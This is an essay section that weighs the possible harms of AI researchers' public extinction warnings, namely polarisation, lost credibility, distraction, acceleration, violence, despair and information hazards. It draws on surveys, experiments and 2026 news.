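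Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) cites a Politico poll showing that Trump's voters are particularly likely to want to stay ahead of other countries. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a campaign message. This resembles the history of climate change as a political issue, in which public concern mostly followed the politicians.

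Researchers could still make the partisan split worse. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which groups take part, and which part of government handles the issue. Researchers have some influence over how the problem is defined and which groups take part. For example, a scientist who describes the danger as corporate greed and appears only beside Democrats helps make the issue a Democratic cause.

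An experiment could separate the effect of researchers' warnings from the effect of politicians' endorsements. One group of Americans would read a researcher's warning alone, a second would read it with an endorsement from Bernie Sanders, a third with one from Ted Cruz, and a fourth would read about something else. If the views of Democrats and Republicans moved apart after they read the warning alone, that would strongly support the critics.

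### Losing credibility

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect people to stop trusting their science. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts in his name, which ranged from a bare research finding to a demand for a particular policy. Participants found him just as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

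People may have disliked nuclear power, or they may not have expected a climate scientist to promote it. In either case the penalty depended on the policy, so the result is only partly reassuring for AI researchers. They might face no penalty for requesting independent safety tests but a large one for requesting a global ban on superintelligence. Kotcher and colleagues also measured the effect of a single post by a stranger, and people may respond differently to a scientist who campaigns for years.

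Later experiments have found clear penalties for partisanship. Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of the 4,260 Americans in his study that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles about Covid-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. Eleonora Alabrese and two colleagues (2024) showed about 1,700 Americans social media posts by fictional scientists, and found that the scientists seemed less credible the more strongly political their posts were. A researcher who supports a policy therefore takes a smaller risk than one who supports a candidate, although the two are getting harder to separate as the parties take positions on AI.

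Most people don't object to scientists speaking out. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists. They also found that 83% of respondents thought scientists should communicate with the public, and about half thought they should advocate specific policies. But people can approve of advocacy in general and still distrust an advocate they disagree with. The survey also asked about scientists as a group, and someone who trusts a university chemist may suspect the motives of an AI company's employee.

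#### Deadlines that pass

Warnings can also make people trust researchers less if the danger doesn't arrive by the predicted date. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks deserve investigation but objects to presenting a date as established science. Someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 has to show that companies will build them by then. Predicting extinction by 2030 also requires showing that companies will deploy the systems, that the safeguards will fail and that the systems will kill everyone, all within the same few years. Laboratory tests and capability trends support predictions of dangerous capabilities much better than predictions of extinction.

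Davila Montenegro grants that Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but complains about what happens when other people repeat the date without the "could". Ord has much the same worry about *AI 2027*.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster should lose more credibility the higher the probability he gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that there is no risk at all. If he gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and nothing happens, her confidence in him should fall only from 50% to 47%. If he said 70%, it should fall to 23%. Real listeners are unlikely to be so careful, and many will remember only that someone predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen.

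Evidence from tornadoes suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But residents get many tornado warnings and find out within the hour whether each was right, while warnings about extinction provide no comparable feedback.

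If AI keeps becoming more powerful and disruptive, people in 2036 are unlikely to think that the researchers of 2026 worried about nothing, even if nobody has lost control of it. The warnings would lose more credibility if AI were useful and well behaved for a long period before it became dangerous.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm too. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. If governments regulate AI and no catastrophe follows, people will probably make the same complaint.

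### Distracting from present harms

Some critics argue that attention is limited, so people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased software, fraud and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told its readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

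*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

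If each experiment divided 3,600 people evenly among the three kinds of headline, it would probably have detected a drop of six percentage points in the share worried about present harms, but it might have missed a drop of two. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful, and told the University of Zurich only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

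A newspaper reader can easily worry about two things at once, but front-page space and ministry staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show whether warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

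*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks such claims into three questions: whether the supposed effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether that talk takes attention from present harms. Critics have mostly tried to answer the first. President Biden's executive order on AI is a prominent case against them. He signed it five months after the extinction statement, and it both required companies to report safety tests of their largest models and told agencies to address discrimination in housing and hiring.

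A topic's share of coverage can be a misleading measure of distraction. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles a year on biased software and none on extinction, and later ran 150 on bias and 100 on extinction. The share about bias would have fallen from 100% to 60%, even though newspapers ran 50% more articles about it. To show that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, a critic would need evidence that work on those harms shrank, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. One could compare how income changed after 2023 at groups that work on algorithmic discrimination and at similar civil rights groups that don't work on AI.

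### Speeding up the technology

Warnings about powerful AI helped create some of the companies that now build it. Transformer says that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide readership, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman recommended the book in early 2015. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, closely matches the reasoning Karnofsky fears.

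The links go back further, to 2010, when DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped start. In 2023 Altman, perhaps teasing him, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Jaan Tallinn, who became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing, led its first big funding round.

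Any estimate of how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result is a guess. Google was investing heavily in AI for commercial reasons, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Someone would have scaled it up eventually, but OpenAI did so early, and ChatGPT's success made its rivals hurry. The acceleration could be a few months or several years. The same warnings also recruited many of the people who now work on making AI safe, and nobody knows how to weigh that benefit against the harm of faster development.

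The broader claim, that talk of extinction drives investment by making AI seem powerful, has less support. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a version of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then increased concern. The dates fit this explanation better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months before the extinction statement.

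This harm is also smaller for the next warning than it was for the first ones. In 2010 a single convinced investor could keep a laboratory running. By 2026 investors had strong commercial reasons to fund AI, and another warning about extinction will hardly change how much they invest. MIRI's staff reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

Governments are a more serious concern, because they could still commit far more to a race than they have. The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by Leo Szilard, warning Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Roosevelt set up a committee whose work gradually grew into the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The letter wasn't the only cause, since a British report in 1941 did at least as much to persuade Washington. The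 letter was also a private warning about an enemy's weapon rather than a public one about a technology nobody could control.

Still, people can accept that AI is dangerous without wanting to slow it down. In the Politico poll that Goddard quotes, most respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it risked falling behind. Acceleration would be a documented harm if memos or testimony showed officials citing researchers' warnings as a reason to go faster. Trump's stated reason is competition with China, which he could have believed in without hearing any warnings about extinction.

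### Violence

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in a public chat group run by PauseAI. Within the next 48 hours, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first man.

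If the allegations are true, someone who took the warnings seriously tried to hurt the head of an AI company. He might have become violent without the warnings, since a young man looking for a cause can find many, but they could plausibly have given him a reason. A person who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone can persuade himself that violence would save lives.

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Center for AI Safety had its own reason to be careful about language after John Sherman's remark about burning down laboratories. Many people who knew little about AI safety cheered the attack on social media, and Transformer compares them to the admirers of the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Their anger seemed to be about billionaires, so fewer public warnings from researchers would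 have done little to calm it.

Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might expect if existential warnings reliably radicalised people. This is a fair point, but radical environmentalists did commit arson in the United States, including a 1998 fire that caused about $12 million in damage at a Colorado ski resort. They generally tried not to hurt anyone. The comparison is also imperfect because billions of people share the blame for climate change, while warnings about AI tend to focus on a handful of companies and their chief executives.

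One alleged attacker is too few to calculate a rate of violence from, but the rate must be tiny among the tens of millions of Americans who fear extinction from AI. To find out whether warnings contribute to violence, someone could list the threats and attacks against AI company staff each year and check what each suspect had read and written beforehand. If most had been angry about jobs or data centers, extinction warnings would not be the main cause.

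### Despair

Frightening people harms them, and may do no good if they feel they can do nothing. The nearest good evidence is about climate change. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effects of scientists' warnings from those of floods, fires and government inaction.

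No comparable survey of distress about AI extinction has figured in this debate. The closest is Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, which found that most Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, but it predates the events of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver from Minnesota who brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, and said he could do nothing to control AI. He sounds much like the people who told interviewers in 1946 that they couldn't do anything about the atomic bomb.

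Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants. The messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they told people what to do. They found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. However, a smoker can respond to a health warning by quitting, and it is less clear what a member of the public should do about superintelligence. Campaigners who use frightening messages about it should at least suggest an action, such as signing a petition or calling a phone number.

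### Information hazards

Warning the public about some dangers can help someone cause the disaster. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. This risk is the main reason biosecurity researchers say less in public than AI or climate researchers do.

In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda's circle, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda later started a small programme, which is not known to have produced a usable weapon. This is about the clearest documented case of public warnings encouraging what they warned against, and the warnings were quite general.

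More specific information is harder to handle. In 2011 two research teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, because someone might misuse them. Other scientists replied that the details would help governments watch for dangerous natural strains. The board changed its position the following spring, and the journals published both papers. Scientists still disagree about whether publishing them was wise.

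Climate scientists rarely have to worry that a warning will help someone cause harm, since nobody can use a climate model to warm the planet faster. AI researchers face more of this risk, but less than biologists who study dangerous pathogens. When AI researchers publish an example of a model behaving badly, a criminal might learn from it, but the developer can retrain the model or add a safeguard, sometimes within days. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and there may be no good defence in the meantime. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a serious problem in biology, because one researcher who underestimates the danger can publish a method that all the others chose to withhold, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

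Biosecurity researchers can warn the public without giving details that could be misused. A voter doesn't need to know how to make a virus more dangerous to support better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But withholding those details means outsiders have to take the researchers' word for how bad the threat is, much as they have to trust AI company employees who can't describe an unreleased model. If biosecurity researchers publish fewer vivid examples than AI researchers do, that may be good judgment rather than under-investment, and comparisons of how much different fields tell the public should allow for this.
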